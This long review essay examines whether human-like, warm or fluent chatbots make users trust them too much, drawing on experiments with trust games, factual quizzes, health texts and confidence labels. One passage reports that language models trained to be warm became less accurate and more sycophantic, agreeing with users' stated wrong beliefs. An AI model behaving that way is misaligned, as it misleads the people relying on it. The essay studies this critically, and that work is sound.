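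This explanation does not involve naturalness. People could respond socially to a chatbot that they consider completely artificial.

*Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014) contrasts Nass's view with the threshold model of social influence, which predicts weaker social responses to a conversation partner people know is artificial. Later evidence falls between the two. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people's practical behaviour towards artificial agents can resemble their behaviour towards humans, but that they show agents less moral concern. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026) cites two more meta-analyses, which found that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, though the difference is smaller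 than researchers had assumed.

These analyses compare machines with people, so they do not show whether a machine gains trust by becoming more human-like. Much of the early research on that question studied robots and self-driving cars, and generally found that people trusted the more human-like machines more. But robots have bodies, and early machines often struggled with their tasks, so a human-like one may have seemed more capable. Even plain chatbots now converse well. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, meta-analysed studies of text chatbots because it was still unclear whether, and when, making them more human-like works.

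### A trust game in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries spent at least four minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed the model not to claim a body or emotions. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, 78% called it empathetic and 75% called it conscious.

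Taken literally, these answers mean that three-quarters of participants thought the chatbot was conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers into categories that human coders often disagreed about. Still, people seem far more likely to tick "conscious" than to think of consciousness unprompted. When they rate a chatbot as human-like, they may mostly be rating the conversation, which is also what companies tend to mean by "natural".

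The second experiment tested the effect of design on trust. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two sets of features:

- **Appearance and tone:** The human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and wrote in a steady, neutral way.
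- **Warmth and rapport:** The warm version showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

Combining these gave four versions. Human-like appearance and tone alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and warmth alone raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.386, roughly the sum of the two effects. Participants did not rate the most human-like version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious than the plainest.

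Participants then played a trust game for real money. Each had 100 points, worth $2.50, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot could return any amount of the tripled sum. Someone who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. The participant would finish with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, or 60 if it returned nothing.

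People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest (*t* = 0.038, *p* = 0.97). With about 600 people in each group, the data rule out an average difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. People also did not report significantly more trust in the human-like version. They wrote more to it, but apparently because it wrote more to them.

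This is good evidence against a large average effect on how much money people entrust to the chatbot, but the game measures whether they expect it to be generous rather than accurate. A person could believe everything GPT-4o told them about cooking rice and still keep their money, because the instructions said that the AI also wanted to maximise its points, and a very competent AI might therefore have kept everything.

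The conversations were also short, typed and about harmless topics. Someone frightened by a medical symptom might respond to warmth differently. All four versions used the same 2024 model, which is friendly by default, so the experiment compared a fairly human-like chatbot with a somewhat more human-like one.

### Cultural differences

The effect may differ between countries in ways the average doesn't show. In Brazil, human-like design made people say they trusted the chatbot more, saw it more as a friend and were more inclined to use it again. In Japan, people trusted the chatbot less, and liked it less as a friend, when it had the human-like appearance and tone without the warmth.

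The contrast is less direct than it seems, because the chatbot in the Japanese study used emojis and slang but showed little interest in the user, a combination that might have seemed rude. Both results also come from questionnaires rather than the trust game.

The results for individual countries could be partly due to chance. Comparing three human-like versions with the plain one in six countries gives 18 comparisons for each outcome, and about one in 20 such comparisons will appear significant even if there is no real difference. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the experiment would usually detect only fairly large differences within a country. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. They had written a plan for the main analysis in advance but did not formally register it before the study because of an upload problem.

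In the first experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, and people in different countries may use rating scales differently. A country's cultural distance from the United States did not significantly predict its score, though ten countries are too few to test this well.

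Cultural explanations are also easy to find after the fact. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people in Japan more accepting of human-like AI. But their Japanese participants found the chatbot less human-like than most other participants did and, in one version, disliked the human-like design. Researchers should repeat the experiment with many more people in both Brazil and Japan before drawing conclusions about national cultures.

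### Fear of betrayal

Human-like design could also fail to raise trust because it gives people a new worry, that the AI might betray them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* makes this argument, drawing on a theoretical paper by the same researchers. Giving an AI a name, gender and voice makes it seem more able to think and choose for itself. It may then seem more capable and benevolent, but it also seems more able to betray the user. People mind being let down by someone who had a choice more than they mind a fault in a machine.

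If the extra trust and the extra fear were about equal, average trust would stay the same, as it did in the trust game. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* offers some indirect support for this. People who found its investment-advice chatbot more human-like tended to trust it more, but they also thought its recommendation slightly riskier (*r* = 0.10). But people did not see Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' human-like chatbot as more conscious than the plain one, so it is unclear why they would have feared betrayal from it more.

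Researchers could test this by changing the trust game. For half of the participants, the chatbot would decide how many points to return, and for the others, a random draw with the same odds would decide. If people sent fewer points when a human-like chatbot decided than when the draw did, but sent the same number whether a plain chatbot or the draw decided, fear of betrayal would be a likely reason.

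The objection is stronger for money and secrets than for facts. Fear of betrayal might keep people from handing over their savings but do little to stop them from believing a wrong answer, because few users would feel betrayed by a chatbot that got a date wrong.

### Changing people's decisions

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether an AI's warmth increases compliance, which means doing what the AI suggests whether or not it is right. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning an automatic flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting aside money in case of problems, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

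They decided again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some participants had a neutral assistant, while others had a warm one that praised their questions and used emojis. Half of each kind also related their explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. All the assistants used the same arguments.

With every version of the assistant, 38–44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. More than half of those who had first approved it switched, compared with only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it. Neither warmth nor the personal explanations made a detectable difference, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. About 290 people had first approved the budget, so by a rough calculation, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between the warm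 and neutral assistants only if the share switching differed by about 16 percentage points or more.

On a finer measure, confidence in the experts, warmth seemed to make the assistant less persuasive. The neutral assistant without personal explanations lowered confidence the most. Adding only warmth or only personal explanations made it about seven points less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Nobody had predicted this pattern. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent at a task that called for accuracy, but they did not test this.

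People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the budget, but emotional trust did not predict their decisions. Warmth may have had so little influence because it works mainly on feelings, while decisions depend on perceived competence. However, participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. People who said they knew more about AI were also more likely to follow the assistant, even though they rated its competence lower.

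The budget had no correct answer, so switching was not a mistake and the experiment did not measure over-reliance. It also did not support the paper's suggestion that people prefer an AI's judgment to that of experts, because the experts could not reply to the assistant's arguments. Participants might have changed their minds just as often if they had read the same arguments in a leaflet.

### Accepting wrong answers

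Yazan and colleagues measured over-reliance more directly in *The Decision to Verify*, the experiment with a warm or neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could also search the web or ask other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (*p* = 0.030). Someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's, though the data are consistent with anything from 52% to 80%. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise, because the two chatbots were equally reliable and the warm one still led people to accept more mistakes.

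Warmth also made people more likely to agree with right answers, by nearly as much as with wrong ones, though this result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers emphasise the wrong answers, but the two estimates are so close that warmth probably made people more agreeable in general. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, much like the final score in the hypothetical 100-question example.

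The finding needs replication. The researchers tested whether warmth affected eight outcomes, including several kinds of checking, and found a significant effect only on agreement with wrong answers. Some of the answers they counted as wrong were also debatable. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, but the researchers' correct answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a basic right. A careful person could have looked this up and still chosen 2000. Both groups answered such questions, so they don't explain why warmth made a difference, but they make some of the extra errors less worrying.

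A chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a habit, since 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit such pages.

Warmth may instead matter when people have to choose between conflicting sources. Yazan and colleagues think that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot's answer without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining whom they had trusted, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. One complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". So few mentions are compatible with an unnoticed influence, but we would also expect them if warmth had little influence.

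### Why correlations are stronger than experimental effects

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, neither the financial chatbot's picture nor its name or writing style significantly affected either kind of trust among the 1,256 participants. The table compares this result with those of the other experiments.

| Experiment | Effect on trust ratings | Effect on compliance or money entrusted | Effect on wrong answers accepted |
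|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, six countries | None detected overall | None detected | Not measured |
| *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, investment advice | None detected | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | None detected | None detected on decisions | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues, six questions | Not tested | Agreement rose, but not significantly | Increase |

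The evidence here gives little support to the third premise, at least as a claim about what people say they trust. The only experiment that found an increase in over-reliance did not test whether warmth raised trust, so warmth may change which answers people accept without making them feel more trusting.

Yet people who see a chatbot as more human-like trust it more. In the investment experiment, perceived human-likeness correlated with both cognitive trust (0.39) and affective trust (0.59). These correlations are substantial, and a survey that measured only perceptions would make human-likeness look very important.

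Part of the explanation is that a chatbot's design has little effect on how human-like people find it. The differences between the eight versions of the financial chatbot accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness, while most of the variation came from differences between participants. Of the design features, writing style made the most difference, the photograph made a little, and calling the chatbot "David" instead of "bot#156" made almost none.

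The experiment could have found no effect of design on trust even if perceived human-likeness strongly affects trust, because the designs differed only modestly in how human-like they seemed. The fully human-like version scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on perceived human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. If the whole correlation with cognitive trust is causal, each standard deviation of perceived human-likeness adds 0.39 standard deviations of trust, so the design would raise trust by 0.35 × 0.39, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people using each version, the experiment would usually detect only differences of at least 0.32 standard deviations. The expected effect on affective trust, 0.21 standard deviations under the same assumption, is also below that threshold.

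Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' result is more informative because their groups were larger. Their most human-like version raised perceived human-likeness by roughly a third of a standard deviation. If the same correlation of 0.39 applied, this would raise trust by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is around the largest effect consistent with the trust game results. Their result counts against a strong causal link, but not against a weak one.

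#### Other reasons for the correlation

The correlation probably isn't entirely causal, however, because some people give high ratings to everything. In the investment experiment, people who claimed to know more about finance also found the chatbot more human-like (*r* = 0.26) and felt more affective trust in it (*r* = 0.33). Knowing about finance should not make a chatbot seem human, so this rating habit may explain some of these links.

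A helpful answer could also make a chatbot seem more human and more trustworthy. Many participants in the ten-country experiment judged human-likeness by whether the chatbot understood their point of view. A chatbot that understands what someone needs will usually give a better answer, so it is sensible to trust it more for that reason.

Another problem with surveys is that people choose which systems they use. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily and 60 used only Google daily. Those who used both found ChatGPT more human-like (an average of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.03) and trusted it more (4.30 compared with 3.47). They were also more willing to prefer ChatGPT for being human-like, even if it gave incorrect or misleading information.

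That may not be over-trust, because people who say they accept a risk of errors may know well how unreliable ChatGPT is. The daily users were also just as willing to accept errors because ChatGPT was easier to use. They may simply have liked it more, which would explain why they used it every day.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues let 60 people use sliders to adjust eight of a chatbot's personality traits while discussing stress, a nightmare or a problem at work with it. Participants saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust. They may have trusted it more because it seemed human, because it suited them or because they controlled its personality.

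### Voice

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that a voice could affect people more than a name or emoji does, but the evidence on voice is thinner than on text. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* describes a 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues that varied a system's language and the medium in which it presented information. People who saw the system as more human-like thought its information was more accurate and worried less about the consequences if it was wrong. This is close to over-trust, but the link with perceived human-likeness could have the same causes as in the text studies.

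A voice can also reduce trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. One possible source of this unease is a mismatch between an agent's voice and its body. Findings about eerie older voices may not apply to today's voice assistants, because an assistant on a phone has no body and people now find it hard to tell cloned voices from human ones.

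Researchers could test over-reliance by having a chatbot read the same right and wrong answers aloud in either a lifelike or a flat voice. They would also need a group that read the answers on a screen, because people may find it harder to check something they have only heard.

### Models trained to be warm

Experiments on users normally change the style of the answers but keep their content the same. They measure how style affects users, but not what happens if making a model warmer also makes it less accurate.

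In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations between people and chatbots, with the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often overall and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions.

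The researchers also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so training on rewritten conversations did not by itself cause the loss of accuracy. Most of the warm models performed normally on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the loss.

Making a model warmer could cause over-trust even if it doesn't change how much users trust the model, because it could make the model less accurate. Suppose a user's trust is 0.80 and the model is right 80% of the time, so the gap Δ between trust and reliability is zero. If training for warmth lowers the model's accuracy to about 73% and the user's trust stays the same, the gap grows to about 0.07. That exceeds a threshold of 0.05 for a risky use, so the user now over-trusts the model.

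The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief along with their question. Users may be especially unlikely to catch these errors. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to check results that confirm what they already believe.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so they did not show that anyone accepted the extra errors. Some users might notice them and trust the model less. A warmer style reduced accuracy in these tests, but a company might be able to avoid this by also rewarding the model for contradicting users when they are wrong.

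## Fluent conversation and other explanations for misplaced trust

People sometimes trust conversational AI more than it deserves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews research in which people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The AI group tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

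These people may have trusted the AI because it seemed natural, but there are at least four other explanations. Any of them could explain why a user accepts the same wrong answer, so experiments have to change one feature of the AI at a time to tell them apart.

### Four rivals

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and they can mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that simple words, large print and high contrast make a text easier to process, and that people find easier texts more credible. On this explanation, people believe a chatbot because it writes clearly and would believe an equally clear leaflet just as much.

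People also treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, especially when they can't check the answer. This often works with other people, who tend to be more confident when they are right. But the confidence some AI models express does not track their accuracy, as Colombatto and Fleming (2026) point out in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*.

Another rival explanation is the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased. Liao and Sundar suggest that some people learn this assumption from past experience with technology. It is almost the reverse of the naturalness heuristic, since it leads people to trust a chatbot because the chatbot is artificial.

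The last rival explanation is the halo effect, which made perfumes smell better to people who knew the ingredients were natural. Gulati and Oliver suggest that users who notice a chatbot's fluent language, politeness or attractive design may assume that the chatbot is also accurate. Naturalness could be one of these good qualities, so this explanation overlaps with the idea that the pleasant associations of the word "natural" carry over to AI.

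Fluent conversation is easy to confuse with processing fluency, which is how easily the listener takes in what is said. An accountant can talk smoothly about tax law while the client struggles to follow.

### The same answers from ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia

In two experiments, Anderl and colleagues asked a total of 1,222 people to judge short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the *Titanic* sank. The wording was the same for everyone, but some participants read the answers on what looked like a Wikipedia page, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and others watched a video of Alexa speaking them.

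Half of the answers each person received were accurate. The other half contained errors, with two to four per answer in the first experiment. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that people could notice without knowing anything about the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them.

In both experiments, people found the answers more credible from Alexa than from Wikipedia, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when Alexa spoke them. People were also significantly worse at spotting ChatGPT's errors than Wikipedia's in the second experiment, but not in the first. Versions without brand names in the second experiment produced the same pattern, so the reputations of the three products cannot explain it.

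Anderl and colleagues think errors are harder to spot in speech partly because people usually hear it only once, whereas they can reread text. They think conversation may also lead people to apply the norms of human conversation, including the assumption that a speaker is trying to be truthful, which makes errors harder to notice. Text that streams onto the screen can be reread but still resembles a conversation, which would explain why ChatGPT's results fell between the other two.

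Processing fluency does not explain these results. Participants found Alexa's answers harder to process than Wikipedia's (5.61 compared with 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment) but still found them more credible. Participants who found the answers easier to process tended to believe them more, but this should have favored Wikipedia.

Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is a more plausible explanation. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of it averaged 3.41 for Alexa and 3.72 for ChatGPT, but only 2.49 for Wikipedia. Since ChatGPT's rating was higher than Alexa's, social presence can't explain why people found Alexa more credible. Participants also rated social presence only after judging all the answers, so believing an answer could have made its source seem more intelligent.

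The researchers did not ask how natural the answers seemed. But participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, even though they found specific answers more credible when Alexa or ChatGPT supplied them. This is hard to reconcile with the naturalness heuristic, which is a belief about a whole category of things. If conversational AI seemed natural and therefore reliable, people should have rated it higher as a source, just as lay people rated the natural drug safer.

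The participants only watched or listened to the exchanges, and the researchers excluded anyone who looked up the facts. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger when people ask their own questions. That is plausible, but people who ask their own questions can also ask the chatbot to explain a contradiction, which these participants could not do.

### Still images of conversations

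Showing text in a ChatGPT window doesn't seem to be enough to make it more credible. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people static images of texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or with no design at all. The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the texts. However, the texts contained no major errors, and format seems to matter most when a text has errors.

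*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) also used still images, but included false claims. The researchers showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish, as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum. Two of the texts were false, including one that promoted urine therapy. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

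| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

People found the false texts more credible in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, while the true texts scored about the same in every format. People could reread the still images, so listening and streaming cannot account for the difference. The average credibility score for ChatGPT's false texts was still below the midpoint of 3, so people were less sceptical of them but not convinced.

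The false texts were most credible in the forum, where the apparent authors were people, which the machine heuristic would not predict. This result is consistent with the idea of "natural" conversation, since the forum was both human and conversational. But the forum also had voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise, either of which could have made people trust it. The article had a photograph, and the ChatGPT conversation did not. We therefore can't tell which feature of each format mattered.

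Conversation can also make people more critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant after learning about it from either a conversation or a Yelp-style listing, both of which left out its inspection grade. Those who learned about it from the conversation reacted much more negatively and were more likely to mention the missing grade. People may expect a conversation partner to volunteer anything important. If so, assuming that a partner is being helpful could make users suspicious when a chatbot leaves something out but too trusting of what it tells them.

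### Is text more trusted than speech?

One experiment appears to contradict the finding that people believe a voice more readily than text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, asked 16 people to look up health information in three ways: by typing to a chatbot, talking to an Amazon smart speaker and talking to a homemade robot. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the answers each time. The paper reports that participants trusted information from the text chatbot more than information from the other two.

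However, only the difference between the text chatbot and the robot was significant (*p* = 0.024), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The difference between text and speech was tiny and could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.628). The study is therefore weak evidence that people trust text more than a robot, and almost no evidence that they trust it more than speech.

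Sun and colleagues also did not check whether GPT-4's answers were right. Several participants liked that they could reread the text and compare parts of it, which is a good reason to trust text more. Anderl and colleagues found that static text helped people notice errors. Both findings could be true. People may trust a written source more in general because they know they can inspect it, but be less likely to believe its mistakes.

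The participants' other explanations have more to do with familiarity than with human-likeness. One said that "we are used a lot to this text thing". Typing was the least human-like way to get the answers but the most familiar, so if naturalness affected trust here, it was in the sense of "natural to use". People trusted the robot least, even though it had a voice and a body. But it could not move, and its voice may not have suited its appearance, so people might have trusted a better robot more.

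### Confident answers

In May 2026 or thereabouts a reader of technology news could have learned that people fall for a smooth manner.

HotHardware's article *The Confidence Trap* is undated, so the month given for it is a guess based on the April publication of the paper it covers, by Colombatto and Fleming. It is headlined as an explanation of "Why People Overestimate the Accuracy of Smooth-Talking AI", but the AI in the part of the paper that established the pattern did not talk.

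Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments with 506 people in total. In the basic task, participants watched another person or a robot choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then estimated the chooser's confidence from 0 to 100. Participants thought the robot was more confident, even though the researchers had generated the choices and response times in the same way for both.

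The difference also appeared when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz, but it shrank when the task was to recognise emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the choosers' abilities, and concluded that such beliefs help cause the illusion. This resembles the machine heuristic more than a response to a smooth manner, because people expected the machine to be good at the task and so assumed it was confident.

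HotHardware suggests AI's lack of emotion and visible cues may be the reason, but the experiment that changed people's beliefs is better evidence for the paper's explanation. The headline also mentions accuracy, whereas the main question was about confidence, and people can think an adviser is confident and still think the advice is wrong.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested whether stated confidence changes which answers people accept. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time.

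To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. A score below 1 means they kept it more often. The score was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labeled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labeled low-confidence. Most people with a right answer resisted even confident errors, but a high-confidence label made them more likely to give in. Low-confidence labels led people to often reject advice that was right.

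This is good evidence that confidence can cause over-reliance without any human-like design, since the label only stated how confident the system was. But everyone saw the same advice and the same label on each puzzle, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Following confident advice was also reasonable. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so even an AI that was right half the time was more accurate than most of them.

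Chatbots usually convey confidence through their wording instead of a label. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a language model, and evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. Citations make an answer look well founded without making it seem especially natural or human.

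### A readable but unfaithful translation

If processing fluency causes over-trust, people should prefer a translation that reads easily even when it leaves things out. Mao, Shi and colleagues tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) with 306 people who thought they were trying out a translation system. The system appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back so that participants could compare the result with the original, but the researchers had prepared every text in advance.

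The original text was either a simple story or a passage from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Some participants saw a version that ChatGPT had paraphrased to make it easy to read. Others saw that paraphrase after a researcher had restored much of the content lost from the original.

| Original text | Version | Quality (1–7) | Trust in the system (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Readable | 5.27 | 6.70 |
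| Simple story | Faithful | 5.85 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations* | Faithful | 5.23 | 6.57 |

For the simple story, people preferred the faithful version and trusted the system more when shown that version, the opposite of what processing fluency predicts. For the *Meditations*, neither perceived quality nor trust differed significantly between the versions, although the readable one shared far fewer words with the original. The original was shown next to the translation but was itself hard to understand, and people apparently failed to notice how much the readable version had lost.

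Their trust may have been misplaced, but not because they found the readable version more attractive. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract they haven't read is worse off, because they have nothing to compare the summary with. The result needs replication because Mao and colleagues tested the readable and faithful versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were rapidly becoming more familiar with AI.

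The faithful version of the story also made the system seem more human-like (6.82 compared with 5.77 out of 10), although the system had no face, voice or personality. This score came from questions about abilities such as planning and understanding context, so "human-like" here mostly means "clever". Even so, the result supports the idea that a helpful answer can make a system seem both more human and more trustworthy.

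This could be a halo effect, or people could have inferred from a better translation that the system was better. The good impression did not reliably make them more willing to share personal information with it, although a very broad halo would have. Similarly, participants in a study by Huschens and colleagues rated texts written by ChatGPT as clearer and more engaging than texts from Wikipedia, but no more competent or trustworthy.

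### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how trust should change if researchers altered one feature of a chatbot and kept everything else the same, including how confident it sounded.

| Explanation | Call it "natural" | Make it more human-like | Make its answers easier to read | Attribute its answers to a machine instead of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness heuristic | Rises | Rises if it seems more natural | No change | Falls |
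| Processing fluency | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Expressed confidence | No change | No change | No change | Rises if people assume machines are surer |
| Machine heuristic | No change or falls | Falls on factual tasks | No change | Rises on factual tasks |
| Halo effect | Rises if people like the word | Rises if people like the manner | Rises if people enjoy the style | Depends on which source people admire |

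Nobody appears to have published a test of the prediction in the first column, which is the one most specific to naturalness. Researchers have tested human-likeness much more often and mostly found no change in trust ratings, which counts against a large effect of either the naturalness heuristic or the machine heuristic. The warm chatbot that led people to accept more wrong answers is an exception, and it is especially hard to explain with the machine heuristic because the questions were factual.

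The two studies on readability, by Huschens and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues, did not find that people trusted easier texts more. But both changed the content along with the wording. Anderl and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which the words stay the same but the typeface is harder to read.

Studies conflict on how people's judgments change when they are told that the source is a machine. People thought a machine was more confident than a person who behaved identically, but AI labels have made headlines seem less accurate. The type of task may explain some of the difference, since people could reasonably expect a machine to be better at finding a faint pattern than at reporting the news.

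Expressed confidence has the most direct support of the five explanations, because Fregosi and colleagues recorded people giving up right answers for wrong ones that were stated confidently. The naturalness heuristic has the least, mainly because nobody has isolated it. To isolate it, researchers could play everyone the same voice clip, telling half that it was a recording of a person and half that software had generated it. The clip would be equally easy to process in both groups, so a difference in trust could not come from fluency. It could still come from a preference for people over machines, so the researchers would also need to ask how natural the voice seemed.

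A single large experiment could test all four columns. Two versions of each feature would give 16 combinations, and every comparison would use all the participants, half of them seeing each version. About 3,200 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations for each feature, the same number needed to test the word "natural" alone. Checking whether an effect of that size differs between factual and emotional tasks would take about four times as many, because the researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two averages.

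## Where the comparison with food and cosmetics marketing breaks down

People learn different things from using a chatbot than from using a face cream, and regulators can check different things about the two products. These differences would remain even if researchers found that calling a chatbot "natural" raises people's trust in it.

### Reading a label and having a conversation

A shopper reads "100% natural" on a bottle of sunscreen, buys it and may never look at the label again, whereas a chatbot user encounters its human-like manner in every reply. Experiments on labels are therefore a poor guide to how that manner affects trust over several months.

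A label can still affect people after the purchase. People who knew that a perfume's ingredients were natural enjoyed the scent more, and most people who expected a chatbot to care about them said afterwards that it did. But enjoying a scent and sensing good intentions are both matters of impression. An advertisement is less likely to convince people of something that contradicts what they saw, such as the wrong departure time for a train they watched leave.

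A company can also take the word "natural" off a lotion without changing the lotion, but making a chatbot less warm may change its answers, since the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to be warm made more mistakes than the originals. A rule about a chatbot's manner could therefore affect its accuracy too.

### Whether people learn from mistakes

Shoppers can't directly observe how safe or potent a product is, as Scott and colleagues note, so they have to infer it. Using the product doesn't always help them judge. If a cream gives one user in 10,000 a serious illness years later, nearly everyone who buys it will be satisfied.

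The most serious difference is probably that a chatbot's mistakes are often easier to discover than a cream's faults. If the naturalness heuristic made people trust chatbots too much at first, they could learn from experience to trust them less, which seldom happens with creams.

But experience corrects people only when they find out that an answer was wrong, and they often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, takes both and feels fine will conclude that the chatbot was right, even if it failed to mention a rare but dangerous interaction. Here, a chatbot is much like a cream. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

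Being able to check a chatbot's answers doesn't solve the problem either. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot's help and could consult other sources. Searching the web made people more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with the chatbot, but people with the chatbot were still less accurate overall than people without AI.

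Users may also forgive a chatbot's errors more readily when it is highly human-like, as Cao and colleagues found in a 2024 study cited by Yazan and colleagues. If that finding is typical, people could learn least from the mistakes of the chatbots they are most likely to over-trust.

#### Trying to break a chatbot

People can come to trust a chatbot more even when they are looking for its faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They had 551 conversations with it and flagged any problems they noticed. They often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

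The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit of the chatbot. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for breaking the law. Someone might confirm that the chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but miss a subtle social bias in its other answers.

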